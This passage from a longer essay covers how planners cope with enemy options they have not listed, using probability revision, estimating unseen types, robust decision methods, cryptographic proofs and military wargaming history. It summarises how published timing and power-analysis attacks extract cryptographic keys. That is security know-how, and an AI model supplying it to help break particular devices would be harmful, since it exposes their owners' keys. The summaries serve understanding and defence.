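In the last row, B has at most an even chance of ever discovering trade, however long it searches. Its expected long-run payoff is therefore at most 2.5 a day, halfway between the payoffs from raiding and trading. Halpern and colleagues proved that if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) and so on grows without limit, the planner can learn to act almost as well as if it had known every move from the start. If the sum stays finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this.

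Even a sum that grows without limit may grow too slowly to be useful. Halpern and colleagues show that in some cases the time needed grows exponentially as the acceptable chance of failure shrinks. In those cases, they suggest that engineers design a robot's actions by hand instead of waiting for the robot to discover them. But when a program can choose at random from a finite range of possible actions, such as the settings of a helicopter's controls, the chance of success stays constant, as in the first row. This can also help with fuzzing, at least while the inputs are short.

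However, these results concern a planner's own moves, with no opponent. A can't discover B's moves by trying them out. It might learn about them by watching B, but B can save its best move for when it matters, so no amount of watching beforehand would reveal it.

### Making room for a new possibility

Suppose a merchant tells A about trade. Until now, A has been certain that B would raid if the border opened, with a 75% chance of a raid by night and a 25% chance of a raid by day. A now has to give trade some probability, which means lowering the probability of at least one kind of raid.

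The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*. When evidence rules out a possibility, Bayes' rule removes it and keeps the ratios between the remaining probabilities. Karni and Vierø's rule also keeps the ratios between the existing probabilities when a possibility is added. If A gives trade a 20% chance, it scales down the other two in proportion, to 60% for a night raid and 20% for a day raid, so a night raid is still three times as likely as a day raid.

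The rule doesn't tell A where the 20% should come from. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, also object that the old ratios sometimes ought to change. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they're having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. This new possibility should take a share of the probability from everything else, and it should also make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because it offers another explanation for what made you suspicious.

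The same thing could happen at the border. Suppose A expected a night raid because its guards had seen lanterns on the other side. If A then learns that traders load their wagons by lantern light, the lanterns are weaker evidence of a night raid, and A might reasonably assign 40% to each of the two kinds of raid. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that A both became aware of trade and learned something about lanterns, so reverse Bayesianism might apply to the first change and Bayes' rule to the second. That works when someone can separate the two changes, but a new possibility often matters because it changes what the old evidence means.

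### What a catch-all can do

A forecaster can prepare for such discoveries by reserving some probability for a *catch-all*, an entry for anything that isn't on the list. If A had given a raid 90% and "something else" 10%, it would have had some probability to reassign when the merchant arrived. A catch-all also stops a forecaster from becoming certain of a bad explanation just because the other listed ones are worse.

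A runs into difficulty when it tries to update the probability of the catch-all on evidence. Suppose A sees unarmed wagons approaching, and would expect to see them before only 1% of raids. To use Bayes' rule, it also needs to know how often it would see them before "something else". If A guesses 50%, the probability of something else rises from 10% to about 85%. If it guesses 2%, the probability rises only to about 18%. A has no good way to choose between these guesses, because it doesn't know what the something else is.

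The payoffs have the same problem, since "something else" could mean trade, a new kind of raid or an outbreak of plague. A can use a catch-all to mark that its list may be incomplete and to leave room for a correction, but not to work out whether to open the border.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A planner may still be able to estimate how large the catch-all should be. Alan Turing devised one method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing* method divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type.

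Suppose Blue has records of 200 attacks, and 12 of them were each the only example of their type. The estimated chance that the next attack will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. The estimate comes from removing each attack from the records in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 199. For 12 of the 200 attacks, it doesn't.

The method uses a list of attacks to estimate the probability of types that nobody has described. The estimate depends on how Blue sorts the attacks. If Blue treats attacks at different minutes of the night as separate types, nearly all of them will be one of a kind, and the method will predict that the next one is almost certain to be new. The method also does not estimate how much damage a new type of attack would do.

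The most serious problem with the 6% estimate is that it assumes the next attack will come from the same process as the last 200. That may be reasonable for insects in a forest, but Red may know which attacks Blue has recorded and prepared for, and deliberately choose something else. If one attack in five came from a planner who always avoided Blue's list, and the rest followed the old pattern, the chance of something new would be about 25%. If every attack came from such a planner, and it never ran out of new attacks, the chance would be 100%. Blue cannot determine which of these is true from any statistic it calculates from its old records.

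### Estimating how many options are missing

Another method, called *capture–recapture*, estimates how many options nobody has listed. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If a quarter do, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

Suppose two officers separately list ways Red could attack. One lists 40 options and the other 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first officer found 12 of the second officer's 30 options, or 40%. If that is a fair test of how thorough the first officer was, the 40 options are about 40% of the total, which suggests that there are

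40 × 30 / 12 = 100

options in all. The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different options between them, so about 42 are on neither.

For this to work, finding an option on one list must make it no more or less likely to be on the other. Some attacks are more obvious than others, though, and two officers with the same training will tend to think of the same ones. Suppose there really are 100 options, but their training makes 50 of them practically unthinkable. If the officers choose 40 and 30 at random from the other 50, they'll share about 24, and the calculation becomes:

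| | Estimated from the lists | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All options | 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 | 100 |
| Options on at least one list | 46 | 46 |
| Options on neither list | 4 | 54 |

The lists appear more complete the more their omissions overlap. Lists from two language models trained on much the same text could mislead Blue in the same way.

The estimate can also be too high. If one officer thinks only about attacks by land and the other only about attacks by water, they may share just two options, and the same formula gives a total of 600. Someone must also decide whether "boats at night" and "a raid by river" are the same option, and these decisions can change the overlap considerably.

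Even if the estimate is correct, Blue can't treat the 42 attacks that neither officer listed as 42% of the danger. Red needs only one attack, and it isn't choosing from the 100 options at random, since it has good reason to prefer the unlisted ones.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Computer security is a real example of two sides searching the same space separately. Attackers look for software flaws that the software's makers don't know about, called *zero-days*, and defenders look for flaws to fix. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, fixing one will often stop an attacker from using it.

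Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017), in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-days from a private group that developed ways to exploit them. They estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of such a stockpile. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws in widely used software such as web browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15–20% of the flaws were discovered independently by at least two parties within a year.

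The two studies measured different groups of flaws, so both figures could be right. A group that keeps flaws secret has reason to hold on to those that others are unlikely to find. Popular browsers, by contrast, attract many people looking for bugs in the same code, often for a reward. Herr and colleagues also relied on public records, which wouldn't show flaws that attackers had found and kept secret.

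Some flaws are easier to find than others, so capture–recapture can't reliably turn the 5.7% overlap into an estimate of the share of all flaws of this kind that outsiders had found. If both sides mostly find the easy ones, the overlap makes each search look more thorough than it was. If the secretive group keeps only difficult ones, the overlap makes the outsiders' search look less thorough than it was.

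Both studies also come from a time when people did most of the searching, with help from tools such as fuzzers. By 2026, AI systems could search large amounts of code for flaws far more cheaply, including old code that few people were still checking. Attackers and defenders can often use the same or similar models, so they may now find the same flaw more often and within a shorter time. That would make it more urgent to fix a flaw once someone finds it. Finding no new flaws would also be less reassuring when every search used a similar model, because an attacker with a different model or much more computing power might find flaws they all missed.

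## Making plans that hold against unlisted responses

A planner can limit the harm from a surprise in several ways without predicting what it will be. If nobody on Blue's staff has thought of boats, Blue can't send a patrol to watch for them, but it can keep soldiers next to the fuel to limit the damage from a raid by any route. Each of these methods depends on an assumption about the surprise, and most have drawbacks even when no surprise comes.

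### Choosing by the worst case or by regret

The simplest rule for choosing without probabilities is *maximin*, which means picking the plan with the best worst case. Blue used maximin when it chose to guard the north road 62.5% of the time. Now suppose Blue is deciding whether to keep the depot open, and Red will send either a small raid or a large one. If Blue closes the depot, it loses 9 either way, because its trucks have to fetch fuel from farther away.

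| Blue's loss | Small raid | Large raid |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the depot open | 1 | 10 |
| Close the depot | 9 | 9 |

Under maximin, Blue closes the depot because a worst case of 9 is better than one of 10. Yet staying open would be 8 better against a small raid and only 1 worse against a large one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that link the climate and the economy, calls maximin decisions "often too conservative".

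*Minimax regret* is less cautious. It uses regret, the measure that poker programs learn from, and picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Closing the depot has a regret of 8 if the raid is small, while staying open has a regret of 1 if the raid is large, so Blue stays open. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policy. The researchers worked out the best policy under each of 100 versions of a climate-economy model, then ranked the policies by how much regret each could bring if a different version was right.

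Regret depends on Blue's list of its own plans as well as its list of Red's moves. Suppose an officer suggests hiding every soldier in an ambush, which would stop a large raid without loss but let a small one slip past and do 12 of damage. Blue's best result against a large raid is now 0, so the largest regret rises to 10 for staying open and 9 for closing. The ambush's largest regret is 11, so Blue wouldn't choose it, but adding it to the list makes Blue close the depot. Leaving a plan off the list could therefore change which of the other plans Blue chooses.

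Neither rule accounts for anything outside the table. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) describes a related method, robust optimisation, as keeping costs down when uncertain quantities turn out badly "within a given uncertainty set".

### Looking for conditions that break a plan

In the early 1980s, analysts at RAND argued about whether to trust detailed combat simulations. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the sceptics challenged the modellers to forecast the war while the British fleet was still sailing south. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight rather than predictions.

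*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, grew out of these debates. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate it many times, varying whatever they are unsure about. They then use *scenario discovery*, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines as finding the combinations of model inputs for which a plan does worse than the alternatives. The analysts revise the plan to deal with those conditions, or decide that the revision isn't worth making, and run the simulation again. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, they continue until the decision-makers settle on a strategy.

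At the depot, Blue might vary the damage it assumes each raid causes. The search would show that the 62.5% plan does badly if a raid from the north causes damage of 20 instead of 10. Blue could then guard the north 77% of the time, which limits its average loss to about 4.6 whether the damage is 10 or 20. If it is 10, Blue loses about 0.9 more per night than it needed to.

In an early application, researchers compared a carbon tax alone with the tax plus subsidies for low-carbon technology. Their simulation had thirty uncertain inputs, and they used a search program to find 1,611 futures that differed from one another as much as possible. The combined policy did better except when climate damage and the obstacles to new technology were both small. The researchers had examined only six of the inputs to reach this conclusion, so they searched the others for a future that contradicted it. The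 search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

That is useful evidence about those thirty inputs, but searching them could not reveal an input missing from the list. The researchers also kept only futures in which the model reproduced fifty years of economic history and technology spread no faster than it ever had before. Such limits make a simulation more realistic, but in a military simulation they might exclude the first use of a new method of attack.

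An opponent creates another problem. Analysts who use robust decision making often prefer the plan that does well enough in the most futures. A plan that works in 1,600 of 1,611 futures is reassuring when the future depends on the weather or the price of solar panels, but Red can look for one of the other eleven and try to bring it about.

Blue may do better by examining its own plan instead of Red's options. *Assumption-based planning*, which RAND developed for the US Army after the Cold War, starts with a written plan and identifies the assumptions that would make the plan fail if wrong. The road plan assumes that Red can reach the depot only by road. An officer can write that down without having thought of boats, then send someone to walk around the depot and check. This costs far less than building a simulation, which many organisations can't afford. But somebody still has to notice the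 assumption, and people seldom write down assumptions they have never doubted.

### What a reserve costs

Suppose Blue keeps its patrol at the depot. The patrol can't stop a raid before it arrives, but it can protect most of the fuel, so Blue loses 5 whichever route Red takes. The road plan loses an average of 3.75 if Red has only the two roads, and 20 if it can also use the river. Let q be the chance that Red has a route missing from Blue's table, and suppose Red always uses such a route if it has one. The road plan's average loss is then

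3.75 × (1 − q) + 20 × q = 3.75 + 16.25 × q

The reserve is better when this is more than 5:

q > 1.25/16.25 ≈ 7.7%

Blue therefore only has to judge whether q is above or below about one in thirteen, and doesn't need an exact estimate.

As long as Red has no other route, Blue loses 1.25 more a night with the reserve than with the road plan, an increase of a third. However, Blue no longer has to keep the patrol's position secret. The reserve would also be the best plan if Blue knew about the river, since no way of dividing the patrol's time between the routes and the depot brings the average loss below 5.

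The main weakness of this calculation is the figure of 20, the damage from a route that Blue doesn't know about. If that damage is D, the threshold becomes 1.25/(D − 3.75).

| Loss by the unlisted route | Reserve is better if the chance of such a route exceeds |
|---|---|
| 8 | 29% |
| 20 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 1.3% |

Maximin and minimax regret both favour the reserve without using q, but they need the same guess about the damage. Blue can sometimes estimate the maximum damage without knowing the route. For example, if all the fuel is worth 20, a raid that burns it can't destroy more than 20 worth of fuel. But contaminated fuel that wrecks Blue's trucks could do far more damage.

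The calculation also assumes that the patrol can limit the damage from any route, but soldiers standing beside the tanks may be useless against an air raid. If the reserve worked against only half of the unlisted routes and lost 20 against the rest, the threshold would rise to about 14%.

Blue can also favour choices it can undo. A patrol can move to the river the day after the first boat arrives, while a concrete gun post on the north road can't be moved. But the gun post may give better protection against the raids Blue expects. Mobility helps only if Blue survives the first surprise and works out what happened in time to respond.

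### Noticing that the model is wrong

Blue could follow the road plan until something happens that its model doesn't allow, then switch to the reserve. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes a program with such a trigger. The program uses rules to predict the effects of its actions. If the same rule fails n times in a row, or the same situation leads to a wrong prediction on more than n consecutive visits, the program treats the world as having changed and starts learning again. The researchers set n to 2.

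Waiting for a second failure reduces false alarms. If a clerk miscounts the losses on one night in a hundred, a program that reacts to every mismatch will raise a false alarm about once every hundred nights. If the mistakes are independent, a program that waits for two mismatches in a row will raise one about once every ten thousand nights.

Each time Red raids by river, Blue loses 15 more than it would with the reserve, so waiting for two raids means losing an extra 30. Until the river raids start, the road plan saves Blue 1.25 a night. Blue therefore comes out ahead if the raids start after more than 24 nights, as long as it still has something to defend after the first two.

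An opponent who knows about the trigger can avoid setting it off. If Red alternates between the river and the roads, Blue's program never records two failures in a row and keeps following the road plan. Blue then loses an average of nearly 12 a night, instead of the 5 it would lose by switching to the reserve. The program could instead switch after a set number of failures in a month, but Red could space out its river raids to stay below that number too.

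Red can also set off the trigger on purpose. If it has no boats but floats lanterns down the river, Blue may move its patrol to the depot and lose 5 a night instead of 3.75, which is a fairly small increase. If Blue instead responded by posting the patrol at the river, Red could attack from the north and Blue would lose 10 every time. A planner that expects tricks like this needs a fallback that does reasonably well even when the alarm is false.

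Switching to a prepared reserve is simpler than finding a new plan. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) describes a way for a program to recover after one of its actions fails. If a truck was going to cross a bridge that is now down, the program lists the situations from which it could resume its old plan, such as having the truck on the far bank. It then learns by trial and error, with a reward for reaching any of them. It doesn't have to know why the bridge is down. But *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) notes that one form of recovery assumes the robot already has a skill it can adapt. Red also may not give Blue time for many trials.

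### Limiting what an opponent can touch

Blue could fence the depot and search everything that comes through a single gate. Its planning could then depend less on predicting what Red might send and more on checking whether anything can get past the fence. Cryptographers have taken this approach much further. They can often prove that a system resists every attacker with a given amount of computing time, including those using methods nobody has invented yet, as long as attackers interact with the system only in specified ways.

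Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, explain what cryptographers need for a security proof. Cryptographers first describe the system precisely, then define the attacker by its goal, how it can interact with the system and how much computing it can do. Suppose Blue radios an encrypted order to its patrol each evening, either "north" or "south", and Red records the signal. Red succeeds if it can tell the two orders apart noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Cryptographers also need an assumption, typically that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in the available time. One such problem is factoring, which here means finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. Finally, they prove that anyone who could break the system could use the same method to solve the hard problem.

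The proof covers any method Red might use to break the system, because someone could run that method on specially prepared messages and use its answers to factor the number. If nobody can factor the number in the time available, no method within Red's computing limit can break the system. Cryptographers therefore don't have to list the possible methods, just as Blue's equilibrium strategy doesn't depend on how Red chooses between the roads. The guarantee is conditional, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call the proof an argument.

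### Finding a key with a stopwatch

A proof of this kind might account for Red seeing Blue's encrypted orders but not for Red measuring how long the patrol's radio takes to decrypt them. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that these times can reveal the whole key.

In RSA, a widely used encryption system, the receiver decrypts a message by raising it to a secret power and taking the remainder after dividing by a public number. A simple program works through the binary digits of the secret power one at a time. It squares its running result at every digit but does an extra multiplication only when the digit is 1. The time that multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied.

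An attacker who knows the first few digits can repeat the calculation up to that point for each recorded message. The attacker then predicts how long the next multiplication would take if the next digit were 1. If the messages predicted to have a slow multiplication also took longer overall, the digit is probably 1; otherwise it is probably 0. A wrong guess spoils all the later predictions, so the attacker can detect the mistake and go back.

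Kocher tested this on a 120 MHz computer, where a full operation took about 0.42 seconds and the time for a single multiplication typically varied by only 12 millionths of a second. With 250 timings, his test favoured the right guess over a wrong one 88.5% of the time.

Programmers can try to make every operation take the same time, but then each one has to be as slow as the slowest. Kocher warned that compilers, which turn source code into a runnable program, could also bring the variation back. Random delays help, but not enough. In his example, delays that varied by about a second raised the number of timings the attacker needed from 1,000 to 10 million, but added several seconds to each operation. He preferred *blinding*, in which the program multiplies the message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker can't predict the individual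 steps. Blinding adds little computation, though Kocher acknowledged that it doesn't provably prevent timing attacks.

*Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) showed how to find keys by measuring a chip's power use. One target was DES, a cipher with about 72 quadrillion possible 56-bit keys. The attacker records the chip's power use over perhaps a thousand encryptions, guesses six bits of the key, and uses the guess to predict the value of one bit inside the chip during each encryption. The attacker then sorts the recordings into two groups by that value and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

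If the guess is right, the difference spikes when the chip handles that bit; if not, the sorting is effectively random and the difference stays close to zero. Each group of six bits has only 64 possible values, and eight groups give 48 bits of the key. The attacker can find the other eight bits by trying all 256 combinations. Kocher and colleagues extracted keys from almost fifty products, and suitable recording equipment cost less than $400. Shielding a device can make the attack impractical but adds significantly to the device's cost and size.

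### A list of channels instead of a list of moves

These attacks used information that the proofs had left out, so they didn't show that the proofs were wrong. A security proof removes the need to list attacks, but cryptographers still have to list the channels through which an attacker can observe or affect the system. This is usually an improvement, since the list of channels is much shorter and closing one stops every attack that depends on it. But cryptographers can't prove that they have thought of every channel, just as Blue can't prove that it has thought of every route to the depot.

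Koblitz and Menezes give an example from TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001, a cryptographer proved that its encryption method was secure, using a model that left out padding, the filler that programs add to messages. In 2003, other researchers recovered parts of messages by finding out whether a server had rejected altered copies because of bad padding or for another reason. A 2006 revision removed most of the difference in how long the server took to respond in these two cases. In 2011, the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the revised method secure, assuming an attacker couldn't tell one type of error from another. Two years later, Paterson and another colleague broke it by measuring the small timing difference that remained.

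Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, reviews the rules that programmers have followed to stop a program's running time from revealing its key.

| Rule | What could still reveal the key |
|---|---|
| The key must not affect which instructions run | Data already in the processor's cache loads faster, so timing shows which data the program used |
| The key must not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program reads | Some instructions take longer with certain numbers, and compilers can add new branches |
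| The key may affect addresses only within one small block of memory | Some reads within a block delay each other |

The second rule is the strictest, and Brumley found that attackers eventually exploited every attempt to relax it. Even code that follows the rule can still leak secrets once it is compiled. The reference code for ML-KEM, a recent encryption standard, avoided branching on secret data, but a modern compiler added such a branch. Tools that checked the source code correctly reported that it followed the rule, because the leak existed only in the compiled program.

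In *Physically Observable Cryptography*, Micali and Reyzin proposed a model that includes what an attacker can measure physically. Later proofs typically assume a limit on how much information leaks, for example that the attacker learns no more than half of the key. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can guarantee such a limit, because it depends on how the manufacturer builds the device and how close the attacker gets. They add that protocols designed to survive leaks are likely to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more places to attack.

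Designers also have to decide which known channels are worth closing. Since 2019, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has had a policy of not issuing security bulletins for timing attacks that require access to the same physical machine. Its developers say each bulletin takes a lot of work and creates problems for users whose certified versions are hard to change. Brumley thinks the policy dismisses too many real attacks. A company that rents space on a shared server may therefore have to close that channel itself.

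## How military staffs and their software generate enemy options

An army staff writes down what the enemy might do, usually in a few days and with incomplete information. It has no rulebook that lists the enemy's legal moves, and it can rarely confine the enemy to a few known channels. Most military planning software imitates or speeds up some part of this work.

### Building a list of enemy options

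The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), now titled *Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2024), describes how an intelligence staff develops enemy courses of action. In the 2019 edition, analysts start with the enemy's likely objectives and work out what its forces must do to achieve them and what it has available for each task. They then identify the "full set" of courses of action open to the enemy, rank them, and develop each in as much detail as time allows. For each one, they list the equipment the enemy most needs and the information that would show whether the enemy has chosen it.

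The manual illustrates this with *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story of the Boer War, in which a British lieutenant with fifty soldiers must hold a river crossing. A Boer intelligence officer tells his commander that the British might leave the crossing undefended until the next day, dig in just beyond it, fortify a nearby village, or occupy the riverbed itself. Occupying the riverbed would go against British doctrine, but the officer keeps it on the list because it would be so dangerous to the Boers. He recommends scouting the riverbed and the village to learn which option the lieutenant has chosen.

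Analysts draw the "full set" of enemy options from *threat models*, which describe how a particular enemy prefers to fight, based on its doctrine, training and past behaviour. The set therefore doesn't include every physically possible act. Analysts then adjust it for the situation. For example, a terrorist group that normally sets off car bombs as a diversion may be short of explosives. The manual also has a checklist of supporting operations, including deception, hijacked vehicles, raids on weapons stores and river operations. An officer who went through the checklist at Blue's depot would have reached the entry on river operations even if nobody on the staff had thought of boats.

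Analysts can find further options by separating the force that achieves the enemy's objective from the forces that help it. In one of the manual's examples, an enemy uses a weapon of mass destruction away from the capital to draw defenders there and leave the capital exposed. An analyst who assumed the enemy would use its most destructive weapon on the main objective would miss this plan.

Even so, the list is complete only relative to the models and the checklist, and a move the enemy has never practised may not appear in either. Army intelligence manuals have long asked analysts to check that each option fits the enemy's doctrine, while warning that an enemy may depart from its doctrine to achieve surprise. The riverbed would fail that check, and it stays on the list only because the Boer officer overruled the check.

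### Why staffs usually keep two options

Staffs usually carry forward only the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, which doctrine treats as the minimum, mainly because they have limited time. Playing three friendly plans against six enemy options means working through eighteen pairings, compared with six if there are only two enemy options.

Even six may be too many for a division staff. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) reports what the Army's Mission Command Training Program observes of division headquarters in large exercises. A division's planning cell has nine authorised posts and, if properly manned, needs about two days to complete the whole planning process. In most of these exercises, the divisions skip the wargaming step, so they would not benefit from any improvements to it in the latest edition of FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual, published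 in November 2024.

Choosing these two options makes some sense, since Blue can prepare mainly for the likely attack and keep some forces in reserve for the dangerous one. But other options don't necessarily fall between these two, so a plan that can stop both a frontal attack and a large flanking attack may still fail against a small raid on the fuel trucks. Planners also choose the "most dangerous" option from their own list, which may omit a worse one.

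To pick the "most likely" option, somebody has to judge how the enemy thinks. Scribner and Terhune (2013), in *EMLCOA 2.0*, argue that the way junior officers learn to make this judgement stifles empathy and creative thought. They say that perhaps the most common mistake is *mirror-imaging*, which means assuming that the enemy processes information and sees the world as the analyst does. Ranking options by likelihood can also defeat itself, because if Blue prepares for the most likely attack, Red has a reason to avoid it.

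### Action, reaction, counteraction

To test a plan, the staff plays through it in turns, usually with an intelligence officer speaking for the enemy, Red. Suppose the staff's own side, Blue, plans to cross a river. Blue starts building a bridge at dawn, Red reacts by shelling the engineers, and Blue counters by firing on Red's guns. The staff now knows that Blue's artillery must be within range before the engineers start. The U.S. Army's *Defining Conditions for Success* lists refined courses of action and decision points among the typical results of this process.

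In the version that Marine Corps University teaches, Blue moves twice each turn and the enemy, Red, moves once, because the purpose is to improve Blue's plan, not Red's. The staff can add more moves, but if it stops at three, Red never answers Blue's counterfire. The staff could then miss that Red shelled the bridge only to make Blue's guns reveal their positions. A chess program makes a similar mistake when it stops searching one move too early.

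The wargame also tests only the enemy options that the staff brings to it. Some headquarters use a *red team*, a group that challenges the plan's assumptions or argues from the enemy's point of view. A red team can suggest a move missing from the planners' list, which is the advantage Schelling saw in playing against another person, but the suggestion helps only if the headquarters takes it seriously.

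### Pearl Harbor was on the list

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor shows that commanders can foresee an attack and still lack the means to keep watching for it. In March 1941, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the Army's and Navy's air forces in Hawaii, wrote that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would come from the air, probably from aircraft carriers. They thought a dawn raid had a good chance of achieving complete surprise. They also noted that finding the carriers would require air patrols in every direction, which Hawaii could keep up for only a short time.

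When Washington warned of possible war in late November, General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, put his forces on alert against sabotage. His men parked their aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also left them more vulnerable to bombing. At least two planners had examined the response Japan chose rather well, but eight months later their analysis no longer had much influence on preparations.

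Wohlstetter explained the surprise at Pearl Harbor by distinguishing *signals*, evidence that points to what the enemy is about to do, from *noise*, evidence that points elsewhere. American officials had plenty of signals, but they also had many reports suggesting that Japan would attack in Southeast Asia or move against the Soviet Union. The signals are much easier to pick out in hindsight. On her account, a longer list of Japanese options wouldn't have been enough, because the Americans also had to decide which ones to watch for with their scarce patrol aircraft.

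One part of the attack looks more like an option that the Americans had ruled out. The harbour was only about 40 feet deep, and early in 1941 the Navy believed that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed about 75 feet of water. In June it warned that newer torpedoes could be dropped in shallower water, but the battleships still had no protective nets in December. Japan had meanwhile fitted its torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving too deep. The Navy's original judgement may have been reasonable at the time, but it depended on a condition that the enemy could change.

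### Millennium Challenge 2002

Red's freedom to surprise Blue was a central issue in Millennium Challenge, an exercise that US Joint Forces Command held in July and August 2002. It involved more than 13,000 people, cost about $250 million, and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf.

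Blue expected to intercept Red's electronic communications, so Van Riper sent messages by motorcycle. When Blue issued an ultimatum, he concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, with a large salvo of cruise missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation, Red sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The simulation already had missiles, boats and ships, and it could calculate what happened when Red used them together, but Blue had not examined that response. Blue had planned as though it would decide when the war began. The result exposed that assumption, though it doesn't establish that the same attack would have worked against a real fleet.

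The controllers then restored the sunken ships and restarted the exercise. This was defensible, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live events that needed a surviving Blue force. The later restrictions on Red are harder to defend. Van Riper said that the controllers told Red to leave some air defences where Blue could destroy them and forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He gave up command of Red partway through. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its official report that it had gradually constrained Red's free play until the end of the exercise was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory. The later rounds could still show whether Blue's headquarters and equipment worked together, but they were weak evidence that Blue's ideas would succeed against an opponent who was free to choose its own actions.

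### RAND's automated Red

Two decades earlier, RAND had tried to replace the people on both sides of a war game with programs. *RAND's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War* (Davis, 1984) describes this work, done at the Rand Strategy Assessment Center, which Davis directed. The Defense Department wanted to learn more from war games, but they were slow and expensive, and a single game couldn't show what would have happened if someone else had played the Soviet leader. RAND called its programs agents. A Red Agent and a Blue Agent made the superpowers' decisions, a Scenario Agent decided what countries such as Britain and France would do, and a Force Agent calculated the results of combat.

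The first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated in 1981, described each situation by its position on fifteen scales, such as where the conflict was and how far it had escalated. Its programmers had stored an action for each of a fairly small number of situations. When a new situation came up, the program calculated its straight-line distance from each stored one across all fifteen scales and took the action stored for the nearest. The programmers had to judge how a step on one scale compared with a step on another.

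This is the simplest kind of fixed menu. Every situation has a nearest neighbour, so the program always returned an answer, even when the neighbour was nothing like the current situation. Davis calls the program essentially a black box, although it convinced officials that a program could make plausible decisions quickly.

Its successors used written rules. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, give the example of a rule under which a Soviet leader treats NATO mobilisation as warning of a general conventional war in Europe. Without such a rule, they write, the model has no representation of strategic warning. RAND wrote the rules in a language close to English so that analysts with little programming experience could read and change them.

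The team planned several versions of the Soviet leader, known as "Ivans", rather than trying to agree on one, and several versions of the American leader, known as "Sams". To create an Ivan, an analyst wrote a short essay on the leader's worldview and temperament, then filled in a checklist on matters such as the leader's willingness to use nuclear weapons. The analyst then sketched the decisions the leader would face in a few important situations, and turned all this into rules.

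During a game, Ivan assessed the situation, revised its assumptions about the opponent and about how combat works, and projected what would happen next. It then set a limit on escalation and chose its objectives and a war plan. It could test the plan by running the simulation forward under its own assumptions, which might be wrong. If the results looked bad, it reconsidered.

This gave RAND a way to represent disagreement about what the Soviet Union wanted. But each Ivan chose from war plans that analysts had already written, and its look-ahead could reject a bad plan but not invent a new one. The team also couldn't check its rules against experience. Builders of such programs normally get rules from experts, but Davis and colleagues point out that nobody was an expert on war between the superpowers, because there had never been one.

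The designers acknowledged several gaps in the prototypes. The rules needed to take more account of how each side perceived the other, time pressure, and command and control problems. The models didn't yet cover enough situations, including conflicts centred on the Middle East or the Far East. The team also wanted Ivan to test each plan against both a best estimate and a worst-case assumption about the opponent, and to make some critical decisions partly at random. They could identify most of these gaps, so they could plan to fill them.

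### RAID and Deep Green

DARPA's RAID programme (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which began in 2004, dealt with a much smaller problem, street fighting between a US unit and a lightly armed enemy. Its software treated the fight as a board game, with units as pieces and a city map as the board. It searched for good moves for both sides and used them to predict what the enemy would do next. Another part looked for signs of enemy deception.

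RAID's Red options came from the rules of this game, so the program could find a route or an ambush that nobody had written down, which was an advance on RAND's stored war plans. But it couldn't consider anything the game left out. If the game had no shopkeepers, for example, RAID couldn't plan for fighters hiding in a shopkeeper's cellar.

A few years later, DARPA started Deep Green, named in reference to IBM's Deep Blue, to help commanders plan during a battle. Officers would sketch options on a map for their own side and the enemy, and a component called Blitzkrieg would simulate how the options might combine. Another component, Crystal Ball, would compare these possible futures with reports from the battle, estimate which were becoming more likely, and warn the commander of upcoming decisions.

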